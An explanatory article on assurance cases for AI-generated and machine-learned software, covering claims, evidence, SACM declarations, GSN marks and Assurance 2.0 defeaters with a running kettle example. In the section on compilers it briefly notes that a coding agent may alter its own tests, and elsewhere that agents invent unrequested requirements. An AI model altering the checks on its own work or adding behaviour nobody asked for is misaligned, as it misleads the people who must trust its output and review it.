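# Assurance cases for generated and learned software: recording what is not proved and deciding on release

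## What an assurance case is, and why generated and learned software strains it

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence attached, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. The property may be security, reliability or anything else that matters to the people who depend on the system. When it is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. British operators of nuclear plants, offshore platforms and railways must produce safety cases, and developers of AI systems have begun to write them too.

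Generated software and learned software both fit assurance cases badly. An AI coding agent, which is a language model working in a loop with tools that edit files and run commands, can write more code in a week than its users will read. A learned component, such as a neural network, gets its behaviour from training on data, so no engineer wrote that behaviour as code. The people who sign off on such systems cannot vouch for every line, and they need a way to record what they do not know.

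### Claims, argument and evidence

*Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, vocabulary part, 2025) defines an assurance case as an "auditable artefact that provides a convincing and sound argument for a claim", based on tangible evidence and in a given context. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. A full claim names a property, the limits it must stay within, the remaining uncertainty about those limits, and the period and conditions for which the claim holds. Evidence is the data the argument refers to, such as the results of tests, inspections, simulations or audits. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. It is sound, in the logician's sense, if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them.

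That last condition is hard to meet because nobody can be certain that the premises are true. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, accept this and set the achievable standard of examining the reasons so thoroughly that no credible remaining doubt would change the decision.

An electric kettle is simple enough to show the whole structure. Suppose its manufacturer wants to argue that it is safe to sell. A small case could have six nodes:

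- Top claim: in household use, the kettle does not seriously injure anyone.
- Smaller claim: no user can touch a live electrical part.
- Smaller claim: the heater switches off before an empty kettle gets hot enough to start a fire.
- Side-claim: electric shock and fire are the only ways in which the kettle could seriously injure someone.
- Evidence on live parts: the report of an insulation test on kettles from the production line.
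- Evidence on overheating: the report of a test campaign in which engineers switched on empty kettles and recorded the temperature.

The argument joins these nodes by splitting the top claim hazard by hazard. With ∧ for "and" and ⇒ for "implies", the step has the form that Bloomfield and Rushby require of every reasoning step in a case:

side-claim ∧ (no live parts ∧ heater switches off) ⇒ top claim

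In logic, a side-claim is one more premise. It has its own name because people easily forget to check whether the smaller claims add up to the larger one. In the kettle example they do not, because boiling water scalds and neither test report covers scalding. The manufacturer would have to add a claim about scalding, and then support the revised side-claim with the record of a competent hazard analysis. An unsupported side-claim is an assumption, and the manufacturer should label it as one in the case. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for autonomous systems under a British defence contract, admit that they often leave side-claims out of their outlines for brevity, and add that a real case would need to detail and justify them.

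### Origins and readers

Assurance cases owe much to British safety law. *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026) reports that until the mid-1970s, workplace safety in the United Kingdom rested on many prescriptive rules, added in response to events since the Industrial Revolution. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 instead set a goal and left open how to reach it, so anyone running a dangerous activity had to justify why it was safe. In 1988 a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. After Lord Cullen's report on the accident, offshore operators had to submit a safety case showing that they had identified the major hazards and reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable.

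In the nuclear industry, the obligation to produce a safety case comes through licensing. *Introduction to Safety Case Presentation* connects the safety case to site licence conditions and the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965. Around 1980, Bloomfield was working for the nationalised electricity company on how to assess the software proposed for reactor protection at what became the Sizewell B plant, and that work contributed to the idea of a structured safety case. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, lists defence, nuclear and rail among the British sectors that require a safety case before a new system is approved.

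Developers write the case. Assessors review it, and in Bloomfield and Rushby's account they do not redo the developers' work, although they may commission their own analyses. A regulator, or whichever body has the authority to approve the system, relies on the result. Each audience may need its own version, and part 2 of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, *Systems and software engineering* (2022), allows the cases for developers and regulators to differ even for the same system. This division of labour is weak when the developers understand little about their system, because their understanding is what the assessors review.

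### From something measured to something useful

Bloomfield and Rushby bring evidence into a case in two steps and want both written out. The first step supports a claim about something measured, meaning what the engineers did and observed. The second turns that claim into one about something useful, meaning what the observation implies for the system.

In a test campaign, for example, the measured claim is that engineers derived tests from the requirements and that these tests achieved full modified condition/decision coverage, an aviation criterion under which the tests must show that each condition in each decision of the program can affect the outcome by itself. The useful claim is that the program contains no unreachable code. The theory connecting the two is that code that ran during a test is reachable, so if the tests exercised all the code, none of it is unreachable. Even this short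 step needs evidence that the coverage tool counts correctly and that the tested program is the one that ships. The step is much harder to justify for a requirements review. Minutes and signatures can establish the measured claim that the review took place, but the useful claim is that the requirements correctly describe the desired behaviour, and a complete review can still miss an error.

Bloomfield and Rushby show how the second step goes wrong with an example from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force asked its Statistical Research Group where to add armour to its aircraft. It had data on the damage to planes returning from combat:

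| Section of plane | Bullet holes per square foot |
|---|---|
| Engine | 1.11 |
| Fuselage | 1.73 |
| Fuel system | 1.55 |
| Rest of plane | 1.80 |

The table recorded damage only to planes that had survived, and of the three named sections the fuselage had the most holes. The figures therefore support the measured claim that the fuselage can take the heaviest damage without bringing the plane down, but the decision was about where armour would help more planes survive. Engines had the fewest holes because planes with heavy engine damage did not come home. Abraham Wald, a statistician in the group, gave the well-known advice to put the armour where there were no holes. His conclusion depends on the side-claim that enemy fire struck all sections about equally per square foot, which the table cannot establish. If gunners had rarely hit engines, the low count would not show that engine damage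 brought planes down.

Software projects make the same mistake. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) examined a healthcare platform that coding agents had built for an operator with no formal training in software engineering. Several monitors checked that intermediate backup events had occurred, which did not establish that a usable backup existed. A separate report computed its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so it left out checks that failed to run, as the Air Force's count had left out the lost planes. The study covers one project with one operator, though Ferris and Bonilla compared her account with the project's records where they could.

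### What a traditional case presumes

Bloomfield and Rushby state that the traditional approach bases justified confidence on a near-complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design removes or limits them. It requires this understanding because, without other grounds for confidence, no feasible amount of testing could demonstrate the failure rates expected of systems such as airliners. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that older cases also assumed precise specifications, hazards that analysts can find by systematic methods, and the same output whenever the input is the same.

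Tracing makes understanding checkable. The kettle's requirement is that it must not overheat when empty. Its specification, the written statement of what the software must do, might require the controller to cut the power once the base plate passes a certain temperature. A few lines of code do this, and a test exercises those lines. A reviewer can start at the requirement and trace it to the code, or pick a line of code and ask which requirement it serves. The aviation software standard DO-178C requires more intermediate steps between requirements and code for more critical software. Developers must write both high-level and low-level requirements at its three upper levels, but only high-level ones at the fourth. Bloomfield and Rushby interpret this to mean that one large step from code to high-level requirements deserves less confidence than two small ones.

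None of this was ever complete in practice. Lee and colleagues grant that older safety cases already dealt with probabilistic risk, human operators and changing conditions. Programmers also stopped checking most machine instructions decades ago, after compilers began to generate them. Ferris and Bonilla recall that assurance then shifted to standard test suites for compilers, checks on individual translations and eventually compilers proved correct. They treat the precedent as useful but limited, because a compiler translates a finished program in a defined language, whereas a coding agent starts from an incomplete request, infers what is missing and may alter its own tests.

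### Code that nobody reads in full

Human review is the first thing to suffer when agents write the code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who answered the question, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code their agents produced, and 51% had difficulty spotting problems in code that looked plausible. Even so, 52% reported that they still carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code. The respondents were recruited through social media posts, referrals and a paid survey platform, so the percentages do not describe developers in general. But about a third of them worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, where assurance cases matter most.

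Generated code is hard to trace to requirements as well as to read. An agent can invent a requirement. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) gives the example of an unrequested rule that evicts entries older than thirty days. Such code may run perfectly and pass every test the agent wrote for it. The fault appears only when somebody asks which requirement the code serves, and few people ask when there are thousands of new lines a week. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) says exhaustive manual inspection has become impractical and recommends tools that link each generated artefact to the requirements, inputs and intermediate steps behind it.

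*The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further, arguing that human review provides no genuine assurance and that an independent agent should review what the first agent writes. People would step in only when an agent flags uncertainty or a change crosses a set risk threshold. This could well be a better use of their time, but the assurance case still has the same gap, because somebody now has to give grounds for trusting the reviewing agent. In the healthcare project, the reviewing agents belonged to the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have had the same blind spots, and the operator had to work out what each reviewer had examined.

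Generated code is still text that people can run, search and analyse. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) points out that where a precise specification exists, a theorem prover can show that the program meets it, regardless of who wrote the program. The team lacks a person who understands the code, but it could recover that understanding for any part of the program it thought worth the time.

### A data set in place of a specification

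Now suppose the kettle's manufacturer replaces the temperature rule with a small neural network that takes sound from a microphone and cuts the power when the kettle is empty. Engineers collect recordings, label each one "empty" or "not empty", and let a training procedure adjust the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Nobody writes down what an empty kettle sounds like, and a reviewer could read every number in the trained network without finding the rule for "empty". The labelled recordings replace the specification, but they define the right answer only for the sounds they contain. If nobody recorded a kettle thick with limescale, no document specifies what the network should do with one.

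The smaller claim in the case, that the heater switches off in time, is as easy to state as before, but its support has changed. The measured claim is now something like "the network classified nearly all of a separate set of recordings correctly". To get from that to the useful claim, the manufacturer needs a side-claim that those recordings represent the kettles and kitchens in which people will use the product. The manufacturer can't establish this side-claim by reading code.

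*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by the safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's nuclear regulator, says that current AI applications generally lack a specification of expected behaviour and reach their outputs by an opaque process. Together these make hazard analysis very difficult and limit what testing can achieve. Stroud, who works at Adelard, raises the possibility that independent assessors will be left with only black-box testing, in which they see only inputs and outputs. Lee and colleagues add that developers discover many capabilities of large models only after training. When a team builds on another company's model, the supplier may also update it without notice, and the assurance case then no longer describes the version in use.

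The two kinds of software therefore need different remedies. More reading time or a better tracing tool would solve much of the problem with generated code, but would do little for a learned component, because there is no document to check it against. Many systems will contain both. Adelard considers it likely that off-the-shelf products will increasingly include code written by language models, so a plant that never uses a coding agent may still buy code that one wrote.

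### Truth, support and release

People easily confuse three separate questions: whether a claim is true, how well the case supports it, and whether that support is enough to release the system. A manufacturer who tests nothing may still have made a safe kettle, in which case the claim that it is safe is true but unsupported. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn against confusing confidence in a claim with confidence that the evidence justifies it. An engineer who was already sure of the design will still be sure after a weak test, even though the test added almost no support. The release decision also depends on the stakes. Under Part 2 of standard 15026, users of a case assess the truth of the top claim and the uncertainty about it, weigh both with the consequences when they decide, and ask for more confidence where the system has to reduce more risk.

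Stroud illustrates assurance with a car's annual roadworthiness test. In April 2026 the car passed, and the certificate listed a nail in one tyre and a cracked rear lamp. Whether the tyre would hold was a fact about the tyre, separate from the evidence and the decision. The evidence for roadworthiness was one inspection on one day, which also recorded two reasons for doubt, called defeaters in an assurance case. The inspector decided to pass the car under rules fixed beforehand, much as a release criterion sets what must hold before a system goes into use. Given the same two findings, a coach company could decide to keep the vehicle in the garage until a mechanic had dealt with both.

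## How a case marks a claim that has not been established

In a diagram of an assurance case, a claim may have nothing beneath it because the author forgot to support it, is waiting for a test report, decided to take the claim for granted, or thought it too obvious to need support. A reviewer should respond differently to each situation, so the notations for assurance cases have marks to distinguish them. A mark records the author's decision about a claim but does not support the claim.

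### The six declarations in SACM

The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) is a format for exchanging assurance cases between software tools. The Object Management Group (OMG), a consortium that writes computer industry standards, maintains it. In OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM)* (2020), every claim carries exactly one of six declarations:

| Declaration | What the author commits to |
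|---|---|
| asserted | The claim is true, and readers can expect an argument or evidence for it. This is the default. |
| needsSupport | The claim still requires further argument or evidence. |
| assumed | The author takes the claim to be true and intentionally offers no support. |
| axiomatic | The claim is true in itself, so it needs no further argument. |
| defeated | Counter-evidence or a counter-argument defeats the claim. |
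| asCited | The claim cites another claim and takes over that claim's declaration. |

A claim marked "assumed" or "axiomatic" ends a line of argument. Authors who mark a claim as assumed, such as that the mains voltage will stay within a certain range, admit that the case gives no reason to believe it. Calling a claim axiomatic means that it needs no supporting reason, which is fair for arithmetic but for few other claims.

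If an author forgets to choose a declaration, the claim counts as asserted by default. OMG notes that an asserted claim may belong to an incomplete structure. A tool can list the asserted claims that have no support, but it can't identify which ones the author overlooked.

Authors can use "needsSupport" to divide work between organisations. A kettle manufacturer could leave open the claim that its temperature sensor is accurate, and the sensor's supplier could argue for that claim in its own assurance case. SACM has a separate element for recording how the manufacturer's claim connects to the supplier's.

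The declarations also apply to the links in an argument. If the manufacturer has a complete test report, but nobody has yet argued that the tested kettles resemble the ones on sale, the author can mark the link from the report to the claim as "needsSupport".

In the first beta of OMG's SACM, "assumed" and "to be supported" were separate attributes. Emmet (2011), who worked at Adelard, objected that nothing should be both and proposed, among other remedies, a single attribute with three states. OMG later adopted a single list, which prevents that contradiction but also forces engineers to choose between facts that can both be true. For example, when an engineer changes an assumption's declaration to "defeated", the record that it was an assumption is lost.

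OMG's *SACM 2.4 RTF*, the issue list of the task force revising the format, includes a complaint that "defeated" and "asCited" are independent ideas and do not belong in the list. A working draft of OMG's *SACM Argumentation Metamodel* for version 2.4 therefore proposes a separate flag for defeat, which authors can leave undetermined. Assessors could also record whether they decided the matter by opinion, by the logic of the argument or by a stated rule. The flag defaults to "not defeated", so an author who means "nobody has examined this" has to clear it. According to OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026), version 2.4 reached beta in September 2026, and version 2.3 remains the version to follow for compliance.

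### Marks in the Goal Structuring Notation

The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing assurance cases. In GSN, a claim is a "goal", a reasoning step is a "strategy" and a reference to evidence is a "solution". A volunteer working group maintains the notation, and the Safety Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021) describes the group's changes in version 3.

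In GSN, a hollow diamond under a goal or strategy marks it as undeveloped, meaning the author has not finished the argument below it. A different mark shows that an element is "uninstantiated", meaning it still contains a placeholder. For example, the claim "Software Y is acceptably safe within system Z" is neither true nor false until somebody fills in the names, so there is no point in looking for evidence yet.

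Assumptions are marked with the letter A and sit beside the goal or strategy that relies on them. One of the Club's examples concerns software that controls the fuel supply to an engine. The argument covers the hazards to which the software may contribute, such as fuel starvation, and then each way it may contribute, such as mismanaging a pump or a cut-off valve. The argument's side-claim is an assumption, placed next to it, that all system hazards have been correctly identified.

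The same example treats a similar question differently, using a separate confidence argument to address whether engineers have found every way the software could cause fuel starvation. In Version 3, a small, labelled solid square shows where such an argument attaches. The square can go on any link between elements, or on elements such as solutions, assumptions and justifications. The main argument then gives the reasons for thinking the system is safe, while the confidence argument gives the reasons for trusting one particular step or document. An author who has some support for a side-claim can present it in the confidence argument instead of assuming the claim is true.

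Version 3 also introduced marks for objections. A dashed arrow with an open head runs from a goal or solution to the element or link it challenges. If the challenge succeeds, the author draws a cross over the target. A dashed arrow without a cross shows an objection that nobody has settled. A challenge can also be challenged. The Safety Critical Systems Club relates these marks to Charles Haddon-Cave's criticisms of bias in safety cases. Haddon-Cave led the inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft.

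Translation between notations can change what a mark means. The draft of OMG's *Annex A* for version 2.4 maps a GSN assumption to "assumed", a challenge to a counter-relationship, and the undeveloped mark to a new attribute called "needsDevelopment". Those mappings are straightforward, but the draft also maps a GSN justification, which is the author's explanation of why a step is acceptable, to "axiomatic". One of the Club's examples of a justification is, in effect, that the goals in two other modules are together enough to satisfy the argument. A reviewer ought to question that kind of statement, and GSN lets authors attach a confidence argument to it. The translation would declare that the same statement needs no further argument.

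### What may end a branch in Assurance 2.0

SACM and GSN have to represent unfinished cases, because teams exchange and discuss cases while they write them. Assurance 2.0, the method that Bloomfield and Rushby developed, is stricter and specifies what may stand at the bottom of an argument:

- evidence
- assumptions that the author has labelled as such
- references to subcases that a team develops separately, now or later
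- defeaters that the team has accepted as residual doubts

The developers must support each claim, label it as an assumption or move it to a subcase. Moving a claim only postpones the problem, because the claim remains unsupported until someone writes the subcase. To accept a doubt as residual, the developers must justify treating its consequences as insignificant.

### Validity as a check on structure

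Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises whatever the claims mean. Checking validity can be very hard in general, but it is easy in Assurance 2.0 because every step has the same if-then form as in the first kettle case. Validity then depends on the shape of the graph, which must be connected and have a single top claim, with branches that end in evidence or assumptions. An unanswered defeater also makes the argument invalid. Teams can assess subcases separately and use their top claims in the main argument, much as mathematicians use lemmas.

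A tool can check all of this without interpreting the text of the case. It can find a claim that connects to nothing or a branch that stops too early, and it can list every assumption for a reviewer. Clarissa/ASCE, the software for Assurance 2.0, enforces the basic structure while the author builds the case.

People have to judge whether the argument is sound, because the tool can't check whether the smaller claims imply the larger one, whether a report concerns the product on sale, or whether an assumption is reasonable. If someone replaced the claim "the relay cuts the current" with "the relay is blue" and attached a photograph as evidence, the graph would still be valid.

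Clarissa/ASCE treats every step as sound until someone attaches a defeater to it. Users do not mark the steps they approve, so a step that three experts examined and accepted looks the same as one that nobody has read. Bloomfield and Rushby mention experiments in which language models translate claims into a more formal notation that other tools can analyse for meaning. This may eventually catch some mismatched claims, but the translation would also need checking.

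Even a purely structural check depends on a precise file format. Wheeler gives two examples of imprecision in *ArgumentReasoning Connection to AssertedInference is Underspecified in SACM v2.3*. First, SACM users can draw a note that explains a reasoning step and connect it to that step, but the specification does not define whether the connection makes the note a premise or a comment. Two tools could therefore save the same diagram differently. Second, the specification's text requires evidence links to start from a reference to an artefact, such as a test report, but Wheeler found no such rule in the machine-readable profile, which predates the final text. A tool built from the profile alone could accept one claim as "evidence" for another.

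### A case with five marks

Suppose a coding agent has written the software for the kettle's temperature controller. The manufacturer wants to establish the top claim that, in household use, the heater switches off within three seconds after the base plate reaches 150 °C. The case has five bottom claims. Those about the sensor, the software and the relay are meant to hold at any voltage the parts were designed for.

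| Bottom claim | Mark | Attached material |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor reports 150 °C within one second after the plate reaches it. | asCited | The supplier's case for the sensor |
| The software sends the "off" signal within one second after that report. | asserted | The report of a test campaign |
| The relay cuts the heater's current within one second after the signal. | needsSupport | None; engineers have planned a test |
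| The mains voltage stays within the range for which the parts were designed. | assumed | None |
| Three delays of at most one second add up to at most three seconds. | axiomatic | None |

If all five claims are true, the top claim is true. But under Bloomfield and Rushby's rules, a claim is unsupported if any claim it depends on is unsupported, so the relay claim alone is enough to leave the top claim unsupported. The manufacturer can still usefully state that, given the evidence on the sensor and the software, the heater switches off in time if the relay is fast enough and the voltage stays in range. This holds only while the supplier's claim has support. If the supplier changes that claim to "needsSupport", the change carries over through the citation and the manufacturer has two open claims.

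If the relay passes its test, the author attaches the report and changes the mark to "asserted". The top claim then has support, but it still depends on the assumption about the voltage.

If the relay fails the test because it takes 1.2 seconds, the author marks the claim about the relay as defeated. The top claim may still be true, because the sensor and the software may each respond in a tenth of a second, in which case the heater is off after 1.4 seconds. Concluding that the top claim is false would be the mistake logicians call "denying the antecedent", which Assurance 2.0 avoids by reporting the claim as unsupported. The team could replace the relay, or test whether the software always responds within half a second and rebuild the argument with the new figures.

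The marks on the relay and the voltage most need to look different. If a diagram put the same grey dot on both to show that nothing is attached, a cautious reader might take both claims for unfinished work and hold back the kettle until somebody had proved what the voltage will be in every customer's home. A reader in a hurry could take both for assumptions, which is the more dangerous mistake. The case would then appear complete, with its top claim supported subject to two assumptions, and the manufacturer could sell kettles with a relay that nobody had tested. If the file format also merged the two marks, the structural check would not catch the mistake, because a branch is allowed to end in an assumption.

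The temptation to label a claim "assumed" when it needs support is greater with learned components. For the kettle that listens for an empty vessel, one claim is that the test recordings represent customers' kitchens. The team could investigate this by collecting more recordings, so the claim belongs under "needsSupport". But relabelling it "assumed" takes a few seconds and makes the case valid.

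### Failures that the marks do not prevent

SACM's "assumed" declaration records that the author relies on a claim, but it doesn't require the author to name someone responsible for the claim or set a date for checking it again. If the sales department starts exporting the kettle to a country with an unstable electricity supply, the voltage assumption may become false without anyone noticing. A team can prevent this by naming a person for each assumption and the event that should prompt that person to check it again.

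Vague wording is harder to detect. The relay claim includes a time limit, so it needs a measurement. "The relay is suitable for its purpose" sounds like the same claim, but almost any document would seem to support it, and someone could change its mark from "needsSupport" to "asserted" on the basis of a supplier's brochure. No test result clearly contradicts it either, so it would probably never be marked "defeated". OMG observes that precise claims can make a case more comprehensive, but SACM stores claims as ordinary text and accepts either wording.

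A citation can hide a difference between the conditions a claim was argued for and those it is used in. The sensor's supplier may have argued for its accuracy in dry laboratory air, whereas the kettle surrounds the sensor with steam. The "asCited" mark carries over the status of the supplier's claim, but the reader must compare the conditions. In an example of how to combine GSN modules, the Safety Critical Systems Club adds a statement that the supporting goals apply in a context consistent with that of the goal they support. The kettle's manufacturer would need to make and defend a similar statement.

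An author also cannot mark a claim that is missing from the diagram. The first version of the kettle case had no claim about scalding, and no declaration on its other claims would have revealed the omission. The working draft for SACM 2.4 includes a "Gap" element for recording that something is absent, but the assessor has to notice the absence first. The Safety Critical Systems Club similarly says that using its notation, GSN, does not by itself produce a good argument, and that teams also need a process of review and challenge.

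## Recording doubts and accepting those that remain

The marks on claims show what the author knows is unfinished. Reviewers also need a way to object to claims the author thought were finished, and later readers need to know what became of each objection. Assurance 2.0 uses defeaters for both purposes. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains how a team adds a defeater to a case, how the defeater affects the claims above it and how the team deals with it.

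### The life of one doubt

Suppose the kettle's relay has now passed its test, but a reviewer feels uneasy about the relay claim and can't yet explain why. She can attach a node to the claim that reads "I think there is something wrong here". Bloomfield and colleagues accept such vague wording at first. They call the node a doubt, meaning a defeater that nobody has investigated yet. A defeater can point to a claim, a piece of evidence, a reasoning step or another defeater.

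The reviewer then realizes that her doubt is about wear. The engineers tested new relays, but a kettle that boils five times a day switches its relay about 18,000 times in ten years, and worn electrical contacts can weld together. She rewrites the defeater as "the relay sticks closed within ten years of normal use". Engineers can investigate that, and they record the investigation as a subcase under the defeater, with its own claims and evidence.

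If the engineers find that the relays keep working, they have refuted the defeater and the original claim stands. They can keep the defeater and its subcase as commentary, because the next reviewer may have the same worry. If the relays do stick, the engineers have sustained the defeater and must change the argument and, here, the kettle too. After fitting a better relay, they can mark the defeater as addressed and add a note on the change. They can also rewrite the subcase so that it refutes the defeater for the new design, which may be easier to follow than a note about a problem the case no longer contains. Instead of refuting or addressing the defeater, they can accept it as a residual doubt under the conditions described below.

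Experts disagree on whether a finished case should show any of this history. Bloomfield and colleagues quote Shankar, of the research institute SRI, as saying that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". Assessors may still want to see which objections the developers considered, so Clarissa/ASCE can show or hide them.

### Passing the result up the argument

Each claim in Assurance 2.0 has one of three values: true, false or unsupported. "True" here means only that the case establishes the claim if its steps are sound. The rules of Bloomfield and colleagues work from the bottom of the argument to the top:

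| Element | Value |
|---|---|
| Assumption | True |
| Claim with nothing beneath it | Unsupported |
| Reference to a separate subcase | The value of that subcase's top claim, or unsupported if it has none yet |
| Claim about something measured | True if the evidence is present, otherwise unsupported |
| Claim about something useful, resting on a true measured claim and true side-claims | True if the evidence strongly favours it, false if the evidence strongly contradicts it, unsupported if the evidence is weak |
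| Claim resting on several smaller claims | True if all of them and the side-claim are true, otherwise unsupported |
| Claim with an ordinary defeater | Unchanged if the defeater is false, otherwise unsupported |
| Claim with an exact defeater, which states the claim's precise negation | The opposite of the defeater's value, or unsupported if the defeater is unsupported |
| Defeater accepted as a residual doubt | False |

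A false smaller claim leaves its parent unsupported but not necessarily false, as with the kettle that might have switched off in time despite its slow relay. This is because a reasoning step shows only that the parent is true if all the premises are true. However, if the smaller claims together are equivalent to the parent, a false one makes the parent false too. Clarissa/ASCE can't detect this equivalence from the structure alone, so the author has to restructure the argument with an exact defeater.

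A defeater, or objection, that turns out to be true leaves a claim unsupported but does not necessarily show that the claim is false. For example, if the tester's stopwatch was faulty, nobody knows how fast the relay is, but it may still be fast enough.

The defeater about sticking relays (D) illustrates how the rules apply to the relay claim (R) and the top claim (T), assuming that every other claim under T is true.

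| What happens | D | R | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| The relay passes its first test. | – | True | True |
| The reviewer attaches D. | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Engineers switch 50 relays 20,000 times each, and none sticks. | False | True | True |
| Another reviewer objects that the relays ran in dry air, whereas steam surrounds them in the kettle. | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
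| Engineers repeat the test in steam, and three relays stick. | True | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| The manufacturer fits a sealed relay, and none of 50 sticks in steam. | False | True | True |

The objection about dry air is a second-level defeater, because it attacks the evidence that had refuted D. It removes the reason for believing that relays don't stick, without showing that they do.

R and T have the same value while D is open as they have after D turns out to be true, so a manager who sees "unsupported" beside the top claim has to look at the defeater. If D is unsupported, the engineers have to investigate further, and if D is true, they have to change the kettle. The rules also give reviewers a lot of power, since one vague defeater overrides any amount of favourable evidence until somebody deals with it.

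The last rule in the first table needs care because it treats an accepted doubt as false, exactly as if the engineers had refuted it. The top claim becomes true in either case, so only the written record tells a reader whether the engineers showed that the relays do not stick or decided to accept the possibility that they do.

### Arguing by elimination

Most assurance cases are positive, meaning that the evidence supports the claim that the system is safe. Eliminative argumentation starts from the claim that the system is unsafe, lists the reasons it might be true, and tries to refute each one. Bloomfield and colleagues trace the idea to Francis Bacon, who in 1620 proposed establishing scientific theories by refuting the reasons they might be false. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein later developed it into a method for assurance.

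In Assurance 2.0, an author can build such an argument by attaching an exact defeater to the top claim. Suppose an electrician has installed a light and wants to argue that it works. The positive argument joins its smaller claims with "and", because every part must work. The eliminative argument joins its reasons with "or", written ∨, because a single fault is enough:

bulb works ∧ switch works ∧ wiring works ⇒ light works

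bulb faulty ∨ switch faulty ∨ wiring faulty ⇒ light faulty

If the electrician refutes all three faults, the light may still not work, because the second formula allows for a fourth kind of fault. Under the rule that Bloomfield and colleagues give for "or" steps, the parent is true if any reason is true and otherwise unsupported. Taken literally, this leaves "the light is faulty" merely unsupported, even when every reason has been refuted. To refute it, the electrician must also establish that the light is faulty only if the bulb, the switch or the wiring is. The positive argument needs the same side-claim, so both forms depend on the list being complete.

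In practice, the two forms differ in what people look for. "The software may generate a runtime exception", meaning an error that can stop a running program, gives an engineer something specific to check, and an automated analysis may be able to rule it out. Looking for faults also counteracts confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever supports one's existing view. Bloomfield and colleagues nevertheless prefer positive cases and use elimination mainly inside them, to refute defeaters. They cite reports of elimination being used successfully on real systems, including the one that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, but no controlled comparison of the two forms.

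In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) prefer positive cases because they think it is better to show that a system is safe than to show that it is "not unsafe". The two are equivalent in classical logic but not in intuitionistic logic, which is stricter and demands a constructive proof. But they concede that most positive cases fall short of the stricter standard too. When a case goes through the hazards one by one, its claim is really that its authors know of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe.

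### Knowing when to stop

Bloomfield and Rushby call a case indefeasible when no credible remaining doubt would change the decision. Developers and assessors can both stop work at that point. A team can fall short of this standard by leaving a known doubt undecided, which is easy to check, or by overlooking a doubt.

Nobody can check directly for overlooked doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that a team cannot know it has found all the hazards. They also think the assumptions people make without noticing are a significant source of error, and call them "unknown knowns", a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Slavoj Žižek. A team that calls its case indefeasible can therefore only mean that a serious search would probably have found any decisive doubt. The quality of the search is crucial, because a team that held just one friendly review meeting may also have no open doubts and feel equally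 confident.

An assessor can at least examine who took part in the search for defeaters, what methods they used, and whether the last round still found serious ones. If the most recent outside reviewer found a fatal flaw, the next reviewer may well find another problem.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, propose searching a safety case for weaknesses in stages. The developers, who should come from varied professions, first attack their own argument. Experts from elsewhere in the organisation then attack it, followed by outsiders, and the developers repair the case after each stage. People who build a safety case want it to succeed, so somebody else should want to find its weaknesses. The paper gives the example of an outside review of a missile defence system, which uncovered a risk of inadvertent launch. Someone involved attributed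 the discovery partly to the reviewers' different mindset, since they had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

Barrett and colleagues expect the opposing biases to cancel out substantially. This is plausible for wishful thinking but not for shared ignorance. If developers and challengers learned about hazards from the same handbook, they may all miss a hazard it omits.

Learned components make the stopping condition harder to apply. Bloomfield and Rushby write that it may be infeasible to discover, after the fact, why a system based on machine learning should have the properties claimed for it, because it lacks the structure and design that could provide reasons. Reviewers can find gaps in an engineer's explanation of a relay circuit, but they may have no explanation of a neural network to examine, so their lack of objections is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

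### Doubts in the reasoning, the evidence and the context

Some doubts survive even a good search because nobody can remove them. Bloomfield and Rushby classify them by asking how the top claim could be false although the case looks sound. The smaller claims may not quite add up to the larger one, the evidence may mislead, or a valid form of reasoning may not fit this particular system. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so:

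P(top claim false) ≤ P(gap in the reasoning) + P(misleading evidence) + P(misapplied reasoning)

They use the inequality to sort doubts, and putting credible numbers into it is a separate problem. The first and last terms both concern reasoning. Barrett and colleagues suggest adding contextual doubts, which concern outside conditions that the developer doesn't control, though they describe their analysis as preliminary. Reviewers then have three places to look:

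| Where the doubt lies | Conventional or generated software | Learned component |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The design withstands two faults, but a third could occur. | The case covers kitchens with running water and kitchens with conversation, but not both noises together. |
| Evidence | People judged the warnings that an analysis tool could not settle, and may have misjudged some. | People labelled the test recordings, and may have labelled some wrongly. |
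| Context | An online service that the program uses may change the format of its replies. | Customers may put the kettle on a new kind of worktop that changes its sound. |

The boundaries are loose, since a third fault may also come from the surroundings. An author could assume that no more than two faults will occur. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to attach a defeater to the reasoning step and accept that defeater as residual, because this openly admits that the step has a gap. They sometimes let a team accept a thin explanation of a step, but they require the team to investigate if anyone suspects that the step itself is wrong.

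Doubts about evidence that are harmless individually can be serious when there are many of them. Static analysis tools examine a program without running it and generate logical statements to prove, called proof obligations. People must review the ones the tool can't prove. Each mistake they make might leave a bug that appears very rarely, but many such bugs could together make the program fail unacceptably often. In that situation, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using a better theorem prover or a second, different kind of analysis.

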